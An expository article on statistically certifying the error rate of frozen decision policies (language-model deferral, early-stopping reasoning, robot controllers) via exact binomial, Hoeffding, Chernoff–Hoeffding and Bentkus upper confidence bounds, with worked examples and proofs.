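# Certifying the error rate of a learned decision policy with Bentkus-type upper confidence bounds

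## A decision policy, its errors and the held-out sample

A learned decision policy is a fixed rule, learned from data, that maps each case to an action. The case may be an exam question, a camera image or the state of a machine, and the action may be an answer, a refusal to answer, a decision to stop computing or a motor command. Such policies make errors, and certification is a statistical way to find out how often. An evaluator runs the finished policy on cases not used in its training, counts the errors, and uses the count to compute an upper limit on the policy's true error rate. The limit holds with a probability chosen beforehand, and the policy passes if the limit is no higher than the error rate the user will tolerate.

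Counting errors is mathematically the same as counting heads in tosses of a biased coin, and Clopper and Pearson published an exact way to bound a coin's bias in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged machine-learning researchers to report that kind of bound instead of their usual rough error bars. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, worked with scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. They used an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus, under which coin tossing is the worst case up to a small constant factor. The "Bentkus-type" bounds of the title are built on this inequality.

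A decision policy includes both a model and a rule for acting on its output. The model may supply a probability for each possible answer, and the application decides how to use those probabilities. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, explicitly treats the common rule "act if the top probability reaches a threshold, otherwise defer" as part of the application. Changing the threshold leaves the model unchanged but creates a new policy with its own error rate.

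### Three policies and what counts as an error

Take first a model that answers or defers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, put multiple-choice questions to small language models and asked each for an answer together with a confidence from 0 to 100. The policy answers when the confidence, after a rescaling, reaches a threshold, and otherwise hands the question to a human. One natural score, which *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses for a similar policy, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. (A policy that always abstains then has a perfect record, so policies that abstain need a second number beside the error rate.)

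The second example is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, studied policies that interrupt the reasoning, ask for a provisional answer and stop once that answer looks final. One of their questions puts the ages of Darrell and Allen in the ratio 7 to 11, with a total of 162, and asks how old Allen will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Without interruption, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens (word fragments). When interrupted after 128 tokens, it answered 99, which is Allen's current age. It answered 112 after 256 tokens and 109 after 512. A policy therefore errs on this question if it stops at 128 or 256 tokens, but not if it stops at 512.

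Dong and colleagues score a 1 only where the full chain would have led to the right answer and the early stop does not. A question that the model gets wrong either way scores 0, because stopping early didn't lose a correct answer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) defines one of its errors differently for much the same kind of policy. It scores a 1 whenever the model stops because its confidence is high and its answer then is wrong, regardless of what more reasoning might have produced. An error rate of 3% therefore means different things under the two definitions, and a bound on that rate doesn't show which one the evaluator used.

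The third example is a robot controller. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). An episode, or one complete run, scores 1 if the controller misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a set budget. The score covers both conditions because a controller could otherwise avoid safety violations by ending every episode immediately.

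People often score the runs on physical robots, and they sometimes make mistakes. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute had separate reviewers recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world runs. The reviewers disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of the runs they rechecked. That rate of disagreement matters little when comparing policies that succeed about half the time, which was the success rate the team aimed for, but it would matter a great deal for a policy with an error rate of 3%.

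In all three examples, the binary loss for each case is 1 if the policy errs and 0 otherwise.

### The error rate and the held-out set

The error rate R, also called the risk, is the probability that the policy errs on a new case from the same distribution as the evaluator's cases. Because the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, R is also the expected loss on such a case. The evaluator can't observe R without having the whole distribution, but can observe k, the number of errors on n cases, and compute the observed error rate k/n.

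Those n cases form the held-out set, also called the calibration set, which consists of labelled cases that were not used to train the policy. Bates and colleagues split the available data into a training part and a held-out part. Any procedure can be used on the training part, and the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went, because a poor policy will make many errors on the held-out part and fail to be certified. The held-out cases must come from the same distribution as the future cases, but the training data may come from a different one.

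Held-out sets are often small because labels are expensive and robot time is even more expensive. Shen used 200 questions for each task. Dong and colleagues had 99 on their smallest benchmark, and kept a separate pool of labelled questions for fitting the stopping rule.

### Why the policy has to be frozen first

A policy that has memorised the answers to all the held-out cases makes no errors on them but may be wrong on every new case. Its observed error rate then carries no information about R, because the held-out cases were used in building the policy as well as testing it.

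Milder versions of this are common. *SuperSuit* (2026), a paper on an interface for controlling mobile robots, reports for each condition the best of three saved versions of a policy, each tested on 20 real-robot runs. The paper acknowledges that this selection raises the reported success rates. The increase can be large. If three versions all had a true success rate of 50%, and each had 20 independent runs, the best of the three would show close to 60% on average, purely by chance.

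Langford pictures the remedy as a protocol between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier, and only then does the verifier draw the test examples. For a decision policy the commitment has to cover everything that affects its actions, so the threshold and the wording of the prompt count as much as the model's weights. (An evaluator can certify one of several candidates on the same held-out data, but only with a correction for the choice.)

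The evaluation must also be fixed in advance. The user sets the tolerance α, which is the highest acceptable error rate, and the failure probability δ, which is the allowed chance that the procedure produces a bound below the true error rate. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), which bounds the success rates of robot policies, also fixes the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions. If an evaluator keeps adding runs until the results look good, the error count no longer reliably reflects the error rate, even if the policy is frozen.

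### The error count as a binomial variable

Once the policy is fixed and the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the error count has a known form. Each case is a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability R. The number of errors K in n tosses follows the binomial distribution, written Binomial(n, R):

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · Rᵏ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n cases are errors. The number of errors averages nR, so the observed error rate k/n averages R. Under the same model, the standard deviation of k/n is the square root of R(1 − R)/n (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). For R = 0.03 and n = 1,000, this is about half a percentage point.

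Under this model, cases can differ in difficulty, and the policy may get some wrong nearly every time and others never. As long as the evaluator draws each case independently from the whole distribution, the chance of an error on the next draw is R, which averages over easy and hard cases. If the policy is itself random, as a language model is when it samples its words, R averages over that randomness too.

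Repeated attempts at the same case do not count as independent cases. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives each task within a scene its own success probability and treats repeated attempts at the task as independent trials with that probability. A hundred attempts at each of ten tasks would thus provide a lot of information about ten success probabilities but rather little about the distribution from which the tasks came, so it would be wrong to enter them as 1,000 independent cases.

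Independence also takes some work to arrange. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every episode and draw the starting state and the noise afresh. Nobody can do this perfectly with physical robots. Vincent and colleagues mention the light changing between runs at sunset, which means later runs come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

### Thirty errors in a thousand

Suppose an evaluator runs a frozen policy on n = 1,000 held-out cases and counts k = 30 errors. Before the test, the user chose a tolerance of α = 0.05, which is the highest error rate the policy may have, and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, which is the highest acceptable chance of certifying a policy whose error rate exceeds α. The two values are equal here but unrelated. The observed error rate of 3% is below the tolerance, but certification must also account for the chance that a policy with a true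 error rate above 5% would make this few errors on the sample.

Because 30 errors are compatible with many true error rates. The binomial formula gives the chance that a policy with a given R makes 30 errors or fewer on 1,000 cases:

| True error rate R | Errors expected | Chance of 30 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 30 | 55% |
| 3.5% | 35 | 22% |
| 4.0% | 40 | 6% |
| 4.5% | 45 | 1% |
| 5.0% | 50 | 0.13% |

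A policy with a true error rate of 3.5% would have an observed rate of 3% or lower in more than one evaluation in five. At a true rate of 4%, this would happen in about one evaluation in 17, and at 5%, in roughly one in 800. There is therefore good reason to think that this policy will pass, but the observed rate alone does not establish that. The same 3% from 3 errors in 100 cases would be much weaker evidence, since a policy with a true rate of 5% makes 3 errors or fewer on 100 cases about 26% of the time.

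Certifying every policy whose observed error rate is at most 5% would not work either. With 1,000 cases, that rule would pass a policy with a true rate of 5.5% about 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested an equivalent rule on a reasoning model solving competition mathematics problems, choosing stopping thresholds by their observed error on only 50 questions. Over 40 random splits of the data, many runs exceeded the target error on the remaining questions. Some of that excess must come from choosing the threshold and judging it on the same 50 questions, but chance variation in the small sample also contributed, as it does in the 1,000-case example. When they added a correction for the sample size, the error stayed below the target.

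What the evaluator needs is an upper confidence bound: a number computed from the held-out set that is at least R with probability at least 1 − δ. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on controlling errors in language-model output, offers a plain reading of one such bound as the largest error rate that the observed one does not contradict. Hoeffding's bounds and the exact binomial bound differ in how they turn the count into that number, but all of them aim at the same guarantee:

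P(R ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over draws of the held-out set and any randomness in running the policy on it. The bound varies from one draw to the next, while R stays fixed.

A certificate is the statement that R is at most α, and the evaluator issues it when the bound is at most α. If the policy is unacceptable, meaning R is above α, the evaluator issues a certificate only when the bound is at most α and therefore below R, which happens with probability at most δ. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α, and certifying the policy means rejecting that hypothesis.

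The certificate protects only against accepting a policy that errs too often. A policy that is good enough may still fail to get one if there are too few held-out cases to show it. At a tolerance of 10%, Shen could not certify any of 22 model-task pairings, although the best model answered 91.8% of one benchmark's test questions correctly.

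## Hoeffding's bounds and the exact binomial bound

To get an upper confidence bound from 30 errors in 1,000 cases, the evaluator finds the largest error rate at which the probability of 30 or fewer errors is at least δ.

Bates and colleagues state this as a general recipe. Write t for a possible observed error rate, and suppose that a function g(t; R) never decreases as t grows and satisfies

P(K/n ≤ t) ≤ g(t; R)

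for every t. Such a function is a tail bound, because it limits the probability in the lower tail of the distribution of error counts. The upper confidence bound is the largest R for which g(k/n; R) is still at least δ. Finding it is called inverting the tail bound, since g leads from an error rate to the chance of a low count and the inversion leads from a count back to an error rate. Any valid g will do, and a smaller g gives a lower, more useful upper confidence bound.

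To prove coverage, suppose the true error rate is R. The bound fails if it falls below R, which can happen only if g(K/n; R) < δ, because otherwise R would be one of the rates over which the evaluator takes the maximum. Since g never decreases in t, the counts that satisfy this inequality are all the counts from zero up to some largest count c. (If there are no such counts, the bound cannot fail.) So the bound fails with probability at most P(K ≤ c) ≤ g(c/n; R) < δ. This argument works for any value of R, so the guarantee holds for every policy.

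The same function also gives a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis were true. Here the hypothesis is that R exceeds α, and a low error count is the evidence against it. Because g(k/n; α) is at least as large as that probability, it is a valid, though conservative, p-value. For all the bounds below, g falls as R rises above the observed rate, so the upper confidence bound is at most α exactly when g(k/n; α) is at most δ. An evaluator deciding only whether to issue the certificate can therefore compute g once, at R = α, and skip the inversion.

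### The simple Hoeffding bound

Wassily Hoeffding published two suitable tail bounds in 1963, and both start from the same trick. For any positive number λ, the count K is small exactly when exp(−λK) is large. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a times its mean with probability at most 1/a, so the mean of exp(−λK) limits the chance of a small count. Because the cases are independent, this mean is a product of n equal factors, one for each case. The result is

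P(K/n ≤ t) ≤ [exp(λt) · (1 − R + R·exp(−λ))]ⁿ

This holds for every positive λ, so one can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

For the simple form, Hoeffding replaced the expression in square brackets with a larger one that is easier to minimise. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, gives full proofs. As a function of λ, the logarithm of the bracket starts at 0 with slope −(R − t). Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q is a probability that depends on λ and R. That is the variance of a single toss of a coin with bias q, and it cannot exceed 1/4, the value for a fair coin. The logarithm is therefore at most −λ(R − t) + λ²/8. The minimum lies at λ = 4(R − t), where this expression equals −2(R − t)². For t below R, then,

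P(K/n ≤ t) ≤ exp(−2n(R − t)²)

(For t at or above R, set g to 1.) Putting k/n for t, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for R gives the simple Hoeffding bound:

upper bound = k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0387, so 30 errors give a bound of 0.0687. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, so the evaluator has to refuse the certificate.

The margin of 3.87 percentage points does not depend on the error count, so a policy with no errors gets the same margin as one with 500. This suggests that the margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare, because the observed rate then varies much less from sample to sample.

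### The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound

Minimising the bracket exactly turns out to be only slightly harder. The best λ satisfies exp(−λ) = t(1 − R)/(R(1 − t)), and Langford works through the algebra that leads from there, for t below R, to

P(K/n ≤ t) ≤ exp(−n·h(t, R))

h(t, R) = t·ln(t/R) + (1 − t)·ln((1 − t)/(1 − R))

The function h is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between a coin with bias t and a coin with bias R. It is zero when t = R and grows as t moves away from R. Herman Chernoff's 1952 work already yields this inequality for coin tosses, and Hoeffding's theorem extends it to any independent losses between 0 and 1. The two results coincide for coin tosses, which Gerbessiotis gives as the reason the bound goes by both names. The extension works because the curve exp(−λx) lies below the straight line joining its values at x = 0 and x = 1. The average of exp(−λ·loss)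 for a fractional loss with mean R is therefore at most the average for a coin with bias R.

The resulting upper bound has no closed formula, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. In the running example, the bound is 0.0451, the value of R above 0.03 at which h(0.03, R) = ln(20)/1,000. This is low enough for the evaluator to issue the certificate.

The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is never looser than the simple one. To see this, hold t fixed and raise R starting from t. The relative entropy h(t, R) grows at the rate (R − t)/(R(1 − R)), while 2(t − R)² grows at the rate 4(R − t). Both start from zero, and R(1 − R) is never more than 1/4, so

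h(t, R) ≥ 2(t − R)²

for every R above t. This is Pinsker's inequality for two coins. A larger exponent means a smaller tail bound, and hence a lower upper confidence bound.

The simple form's growth rate has a 4 where the sharper form's has 1/(R(1 − R)). These are equal only at R = 1/2, so the simple form is looser at any other error rate. The quantity R(1 − R) is the variance of the loss on one case. At an error rate of 5% it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the 0.25 that the simple form assumes. In effect, the simple form adds the margin that would suit a policy that errs half the time, whatever the policy's actual record. The two forms nearly agree when a policy does err half the time. For 500 errors in 1,000 cases, the simple form gives 0.5387 and the sharper one gives 0.5386.

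Langford also lists an intermediate formula, which needs no more than a pocket calculator and still takes account of the error count:

upper bound = k/n + √(2(k/n)·ln(1/δ)/n) + 2·ln(1/δ)/n

For 30 errors in 1,000, it gives 0.0494, just low enough to pass. The middle term shrinks with the observed error rate and vanishes when there are no errors, leaving a margin proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. For nearly perfect policies, the simple form is therefore looser by a factor that grows with n. With no errors in 1,000 cases, the simple bound is 3.9% and the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is 0.3%.

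### The exact binomial bound

Both of Hoeffding's inequalities replace the probability of a low count with something larger. For a binary loss this is unnecessary, since the binomial formula gives the probability itself. One can simply take

g(k/n; R) = P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k)

which is the sum of C(n, j) · Rʲ · (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ʲ over all j from 0 to k. If k is less than n, this sum falls continuously from 1 to 0 as R rises from 0 to 1. It therefore equals δ at exactly one value of R, and that value is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. (If the policy errs on every case, the bound is 1.)

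Software usually computes the bound as a quantile of a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

upper bound = the (1 − δ)-quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

The binomial and beta distributions are linked through uniform random numbers. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each of the n cases and record an error whenever it is below R, there are k errors or fewer exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least R. That number follows the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k), so the chance of k errors or fewer is the chance that a variable with this distribution is at least R, which equals δ when R is the (1 − δ)-quantile. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves and reuse their benchmarks, uses the corresponding lower limit on a success rate. With k successes in n trials, that limit is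 the δ-quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1).

For 30 errors in 1,000, the 95% quantile of Beta(31, 970) is 0.0405. Many statistical packages return a two-sided interval by default, which splits δ between the two ends. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for the same data is 0.0426, so an evaluator who reports it is using δ = 0.025. This is safe but needlessly strict when only high error rates matter.

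| Bound | g at R = 5% (the p-value) | Upper bound on R | Certificate at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.45 | 0.0687 | refused |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | 0.0076 | 0.0451 | issued |
| Exact binomial | 0.0013 | 0.0405 | issued |

The p-values differ far more than the bounds do. The simple form gives no evidence against an error rate of 5%, although the true chance of so few errors at that rate is about one in 800. The Chernoff–Hoeffding p-value is about six times too large. All of that excess comes from Markov's inequality, which is the only inexact step in the derivation when the loss is binary.

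Bates and colleagues therefore recommend the exact bound whenever the loss is binary. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is still useful because it also holds for fractional losses, where the exact bound doesn't apply. Bentkus's inequality covers these losses too, using the binomial tail probability multiplied by e. Wu and Seldin (2022) add in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* that the binomial tail bound, though slightly tighter, does not extend to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of rules drawn at random from a learned distribution.

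### Why "exact" still means at least 1 − δ

The bound is called exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation. Its coverage generally does not equal the nominal level. Error counts are whole numbers, so the bound can take only n + 1 values, and the chance that it falls below R jumps as R passes each of them.

With n = 1,000 and a policy whose true error rate is exactly 5%, the exact bound fails, meaning it falls below 5%, if the policy makes 38 errors or fewer. This happens about 4.4% of the time. At 39 errors the bound is above 5%. If it also failed there, the failure probability would rise to about 6%, which is more than δ = 0.05 permits. No cut-off gives a failure probability of exactly 5%, so the highest permitted value is about 4.4%.

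The effect is much larger in small samples. With 20 cases and no errors, the bound is 13.9%, the lowest it can be for that sample size. If the true error rate is 10%, the bound is therefore always above it, and coverage is 100% instead of 95%. At a true rate of 20%, coverage is 98.8%.

The bound's failure probability approaches δ when R lies just above one of the bound's n + 1 possible values, and is lower elsewhere. Langford, who calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight", therefore slightly overstates the failure rate in saying that the bound fails exactly a δ portion of the time for a classifier with a large enough true error. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, found Langford's proof closer to an intuitive argument than to a proof and wrote a formal one. They add up the probabilities of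 all the counts at which the bound would fall below R, which form a lower tail of the binomial distribution. The last step, where the whole-number counts matter, is a strict inequality. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, proves the same result for the lower limit on a success rate and also describes that limit as conservative because the count is discrete.

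Still, among bounds that never decrease as errors increase, none with the same guarantee can be lower than the exact bound at any error count. Suppose another such bound is lower at some count k, and choose a true error rate between the two bounds at k. A policy with that rate makes k errors or fewer with probability above δ, and whenever it does, the other bound is below the true rate, so the other bound lacks the guarantee.

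### Langford's case against the usual error bars

For classifiers, Langford calls the exact bound the test set bound. Langford contrasts it with the usual practice of computing the mean and variance of the test errors, treating the observed error rate as normally distributed, and reporting the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford considers this practice a holdover from a time of limited computing power. To compare the two methods, Langford trained decision trees on public datasets and plotted both kinds of interval for each. Some of the two-standard-deviation intervals extended below 0 or above 1. Worse, a classifier with no test errors got an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that a finite test can show its true error rate to be exactly zero.

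The running example shows a milder version of the problem. A one-sided 95% limit based on the normal distribution is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.0054 = 0.0389, which is lower than the exact bound of 0.0405 but does not guarantee 95% coverage. For a policy with a true error rate of 3.9%, the normal limit falls below the true rate in about 8% of evaluations instead of the intended 5%.

Langford also gives an example with frequent errors, a weather classifier that always predicts "not rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. With a total failure probability of 0.1 split between the lower and upper bounds, the simple Hoeffding formula gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.50 for the true error rate, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. The intervals differ only modestly because 38% is not far from one half.

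Recent work on learned policies mostly follows this advice when outcomes are binary. GS and colleagues chose the Clopper–Pearson bound for their controllers because its guarantee holds at every sample size, and running a very large number of test episodes is often impractical. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it as a safe default. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), on safety filters for agents with unreliable sensors, considers the Wilson interval as an alternative. This interval is a refined normal approximation and is usually narrower. The paper rejects it because its coverage can drop below the stated level, particularly for probabilities near 0 or 1, and the paper's safety proof requires coverage to be at least that level in every case.

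### A randomised bound for robot policies

The slack left by whole-number counts matters most when there are few cases, and robot evaluations often have fewer than 50. Vincent and colleagues remove this slack by adding a random number to the count. They bound the success rate p from below, which is equivalent to bounding the error rate R = 1 − p from above.

Suppose the policy succeeds s times in n runs. The evaluator draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and, apart from a few extreme cases, solves

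P(S ≤ s − 1) + U·P(S = s) = 1 − δ

for p, where S is a binomial count of successes with success rate p. Because s + U varies continuously, the coverage can equal 1 − δ exactly. Setting U = 0 gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, and as U approaches 1 the answer approaches the Clopper–Pearson bound for one more success. So the most that the randomisation can gain is the equivalent of one extra success. In the running example, it would put the upper bound on the error rate somewhere between 0.0394 and 0.0405.

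The resulting bound is uniformly most accurate, which means that for any true success rate p and any value p₀ below p, it has the smallest probability of landing at or below p₀ among all lower bounds with the required confidence. It therefore underestimates p by the smallest possible amount on average, for every p. Vincent and colleagues call this average underestimate the expected shortage, and they devised a way to compute its largest value over all p.

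This does not contradict the argument that no rule of the same kind can beat the exact bound, because that argument concerned rules that use only the error count. The randomised bound also uses U, so two evaluators with identical data can reach different verdicts. An evaluator could also redraw U until the policy passes, which would destroy the guarantee, so the protocol has to allow only one draw. The gain can be worth this trouble with 40 or 50 cases, but it hardly seems worth it with 1,000.

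In their hardware test, Vincent and colleagues ran a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They ran it 50 times with another red object in view and 50 times with other objects, none of them red. It succeeded 4 times in the first setting, where it tended to move towards the red cup but often failed to grasp it, and 38 times in the second. At 95% confidence, their lower bounds on the success rate were 0.035 and 0.641. The Clopper–Pearson bounds for the same counts are about 0.028 and 0.64, so the randomisation made a visible difference only in the first setting. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the policy only in the second setting, where the observed rate was 76% but the lower bound is only four percentage points above the requirement.

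Vincent and colleagues tested the guarantee in simulation. They took five policies, each trained for a different manipulation task, and changed colours in the scenes. For each task they ran 4,000 episodes, split them into 100 batches of 40, and computed a 95% lower bound from each batch. They then compared the bounds with a success rate estimated from 1,000 episodes. The bounds held in 97%, 94%, 90%, 97% and 96% of batches for the five tasks. With only 100 bounds per task, the 90% could be due to chance. If the true coverage is 95%, a given task will show 90% or less about 3% of the time, and at least one of five tasks will do so about 13% of the time. The average underestimate was also close to the theoretical prediction, for example 0.114 against 0.115 on a task in which the robot lifts a cube.

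## Bentkus's inequality and the factor e

The exact binomial bound requires every loss to be 0 or 1. An evaluator might score a policy that fills in forms by the share of fields it gets wrong, so that one wrong field in five is a loss of 0.2. The sum of such losses isn't binomial, and its distribution depends on details the evaluator does not know. Bentkus (2004) proved in *On Hoeffding's Inequalities* that the tail probability of this sum is still at most a constant factor times the binomial tail probability.

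Let Z be the sum of n independent losses, each between 0 and 1, and let p be the average of their means. For every whole number x,

P(Z ≥ x) ≤ e · P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ x)

where e = 2.718… is the base of the natural logarithm. The losses may have different distributions, and only the average of their means enters the bound.

Certification is concerned with low totals, so one applies the theorem to 1 minus each loss. The total loss is at most k exactly when these complements add up to at least n − k. The result, for losses with mean R and every whole number k, is

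P(Z ≤ k) ≤ e · P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k)

Inverting the right-hand side gives the Bentkus bound. When the total is a whole number, this is the exact binomial bound with δ/e in place of δ. With 30 errors in 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, δ/e is 0.0184 and the Bentkus bound is 0.0434. This lies between the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, which is 0.0405, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which is 0.0451.

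### The proof

Hoeffding's proof starts from a step function, equal to 1 when Z is at least x and 0 otherwise, and replaces it with an exponential curve that is never lower. Bentkus replaces it with a hinge. This function is zero up to some point a below x, then rises in a straight line and passes through 1 at x. Its formula is (z − a)₊/(x − a), where the subscript plus means that negative values become zero. Since the hinge is never below the step function,

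P(Z ≥ x) ≤ E(Z − a)₊ / (x − a)

for every a below x, where E stands for the mean.

The next step is to replace each loss with a coin toss that has the same mean. A loss of 0.3, for example, becomes a toss that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This only adds noise with mean zero. A hinge is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and such noise can't lower the mean of a convex function (Jensen's inequality). Replacing the losses one at a time therefore shows that E(Z − a)₊ is largest when every loss is a coin toss. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015) prove the step this way in *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method*. Bentkus instead compares the convex function with the straight line joining its two end values, the same comparison that extends the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound to fractional losses.

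These coins may still have different probabilities in general, but in certification the probabilities are equal because the held-out cases come from one distribution and each loss has mean R. For the general theorem, Bentkus cites a 1956 result of Hoeffding's that replacing the probabilities with their average cannot lower the mean of a convex function of the number of ones. Two coins show why. Replacing both probabilities with their average raises the chances of two ones and of two zeros by the same amount d, and lowers the chance of exactly one by 2d. A convex function's values at 0 and 2 add up to at least twice its value at 1, so its mean cannot fall. Repeating this over pairs of coins brings all the probabilities to their average.

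The sum is now a binomial variable S. Write T(z) for P(S ≥ z). The mean of (S − a)₊ equals the area under T to the right of a, so

P(Z ≥ x) ≤ (area under T from a onwards) / (x − a)

Bentkus now uses the fact that the binomial tail is log-concave: each ratio T(k + 1)/T(k) is no larger than the one before. On a logarithmic scale the tail therefore bends downwards and lies below its tangent at x. In other words, there is a positive number b such that

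T(z) ≤ T(x) · exp(−b(z − x))

for every z. The area under this exponential from a onwards is T(x) · exp(b(x − a))/b. Dividing by x − a and writing u for b(x − a) leaves

P(Z ≥ x) ≤ T(x) · eᵘ/u

We are free to choose a, and therefore u. The function eᵘ/u is smallest at u = 1, where it equals e, and this gives the constant. For this u, the hinge starts at a distance 1/b below x. Bentkus took this last argument from a 1999 paper by Iosif Pinelis, and credits Bretagnolle and Kemperman with earlier proofs of the case used here.

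### What the hinge gains over the exponential

Exponentials were the standard choice because, for independent losses, the mean of the exponential of the sum is a product with one factor per case. Pinelis (2015), in *Optimal binomial, Poisson, and normal left-tail domination*, identifies the loss of this property as the main difficulty in working with other functions. Bentkus avoids this difficulty by comparing the whole sum with a binomial variable, whose tail a computer can evaluate directly. Bentkus also shows that no bound of the form "some quantity to the power n" can improve on Hoeffding's, so any improvement had to take a different form.

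A hinge always gives at least as tight a bound as an exponential. An exponential scaled to equal 1 at x lies above its tangent there because it is convex, and above zero because it is positive. It therefore lies above the hinge that follows the tangent down to zero and then stays at zero, so the hinge has the smaller mean. Pelekis and colleagues show that hinges are the best choice among all non-negative convex functions that increase beyond x.

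So the bound is at least as tight as Chernoff–Hoeffding until the log-concavity step, which is the only step that can make it looser. In the running example, the true chance of 30 errors or fewer at an error rate of 5% is 0.0013, and Chernoff–Hoeffding gives 0.0076. The best hinge slopes downwards at low counts, reaches zero at 32 errors, and gives 0.0025. Multiplying the binomial tail by e gives 0.0035.

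This suggests skipping the last step. For each candidate R, a program can compute

the smallest value, over whole numbers w above k, of E(w − K)₊ / (w − k)

with K binomial, and invert that. For 30 errors in 1,000 the resulting upper bound is 0.0426 instead of 0.0434. The formula also holds for fractional losses, with the total loss in place of k, and it is never looser than the Chernoff–Hoeffding or the Bentkus bound. The price is a short sum in place of a single call to a library function.

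Michel Talagrand improved Hoeffding's inequality in 1995 by inserting a missing factor, but his result contains a constant whose numerical value he left to others, so an evaluator can't compute a bound from it. Bentkus also treats the case where a limit on the variance is known. The proof then uses the square of a hinge, and the constant rises to e²/2, about 3.7. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) also starts from the squared hinge, but omits the log-concavity step and inverts the hinge bound directly. The resulting bounds hold at every sample size up to a chosen maximum.

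### Totals that are not whole numbers

The theorem as stated covers only whole-number totals, but fractional losses can add up to a total such as 30.2. Putting such a total directly into the binomial tail can make the inequality false. Suppose there is a single case, and its loss is always 0.9. The total is then at most 0.9 with probability 1. A binary variable with mean 0.9 is at most 0.9 only when it equals 0, which has probability 0.1, and e times that is about 0.27. No constant factor would repair the inequality, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as the constant loss approaches 1.

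Bentkus's solution is to interpolate the tail between whole numbers on a logarithmic scale. Write F(j) for P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ j). For a total of j + λ, with λ between 0 and 1, the interpolated value is

F(j)^(1−λ) · F(j + 1)^λ

and the inequality then holds for every total. In the single-case example the interpolated tail is 0.79, and e times that is safely above 1. *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities* (2015) uses this formula for physics experiments that take the form of games, because the scores in many of these games take more than two values.

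Bates and colleagues instead round the total up to the next whole number. This is valid because a total of at most 30.2 is also at most 31, so the whole-number theorem applies and an ordinary binomial function gives the p-value. Rounding makes the p-value somewhat larger than necessary. With a total loss of 30.2 on 1,000 cases, the p-value at an error rate of 5% is 0.0060 after rounding and 0.0039 with interpolation.

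With binary losses, the total is already a whole number, so rounding up should not change it. But a program that stores the observed error rate and multiplies it by n can get the wrong count. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.07 × 100 comes out slightly above 7, and rounding up turns it into 8. Suppose the policy made 7 errors on 100 cases, with α = 0.145 and δ = 0.05. The Bentkus p-value is 0.046, so the policy should pass. If the program counts 8 errors, the Bentkus p-value becomes 0.10. The Chernoff–Hoeffding p-value is 0.066, which is also above δ, so the policy fails. This mistake can only make the bound too high, so the guarantee still holds, but a policy that should pass can fail. Storing the error count instead of the rate avoids the problem.

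### How much of the constant is necessary

Bentkus proved the theorem for martingales, where each loss may depend on the earlier ones as long as its mean given the past equals a value fixed beforehand. Bentkus puts the best possible constant for this version between 2 and e. The upper bound comes from the proof above, and the lower bound comes from an exact result for losses with mean 1/2 that Bentkus published in 2001.

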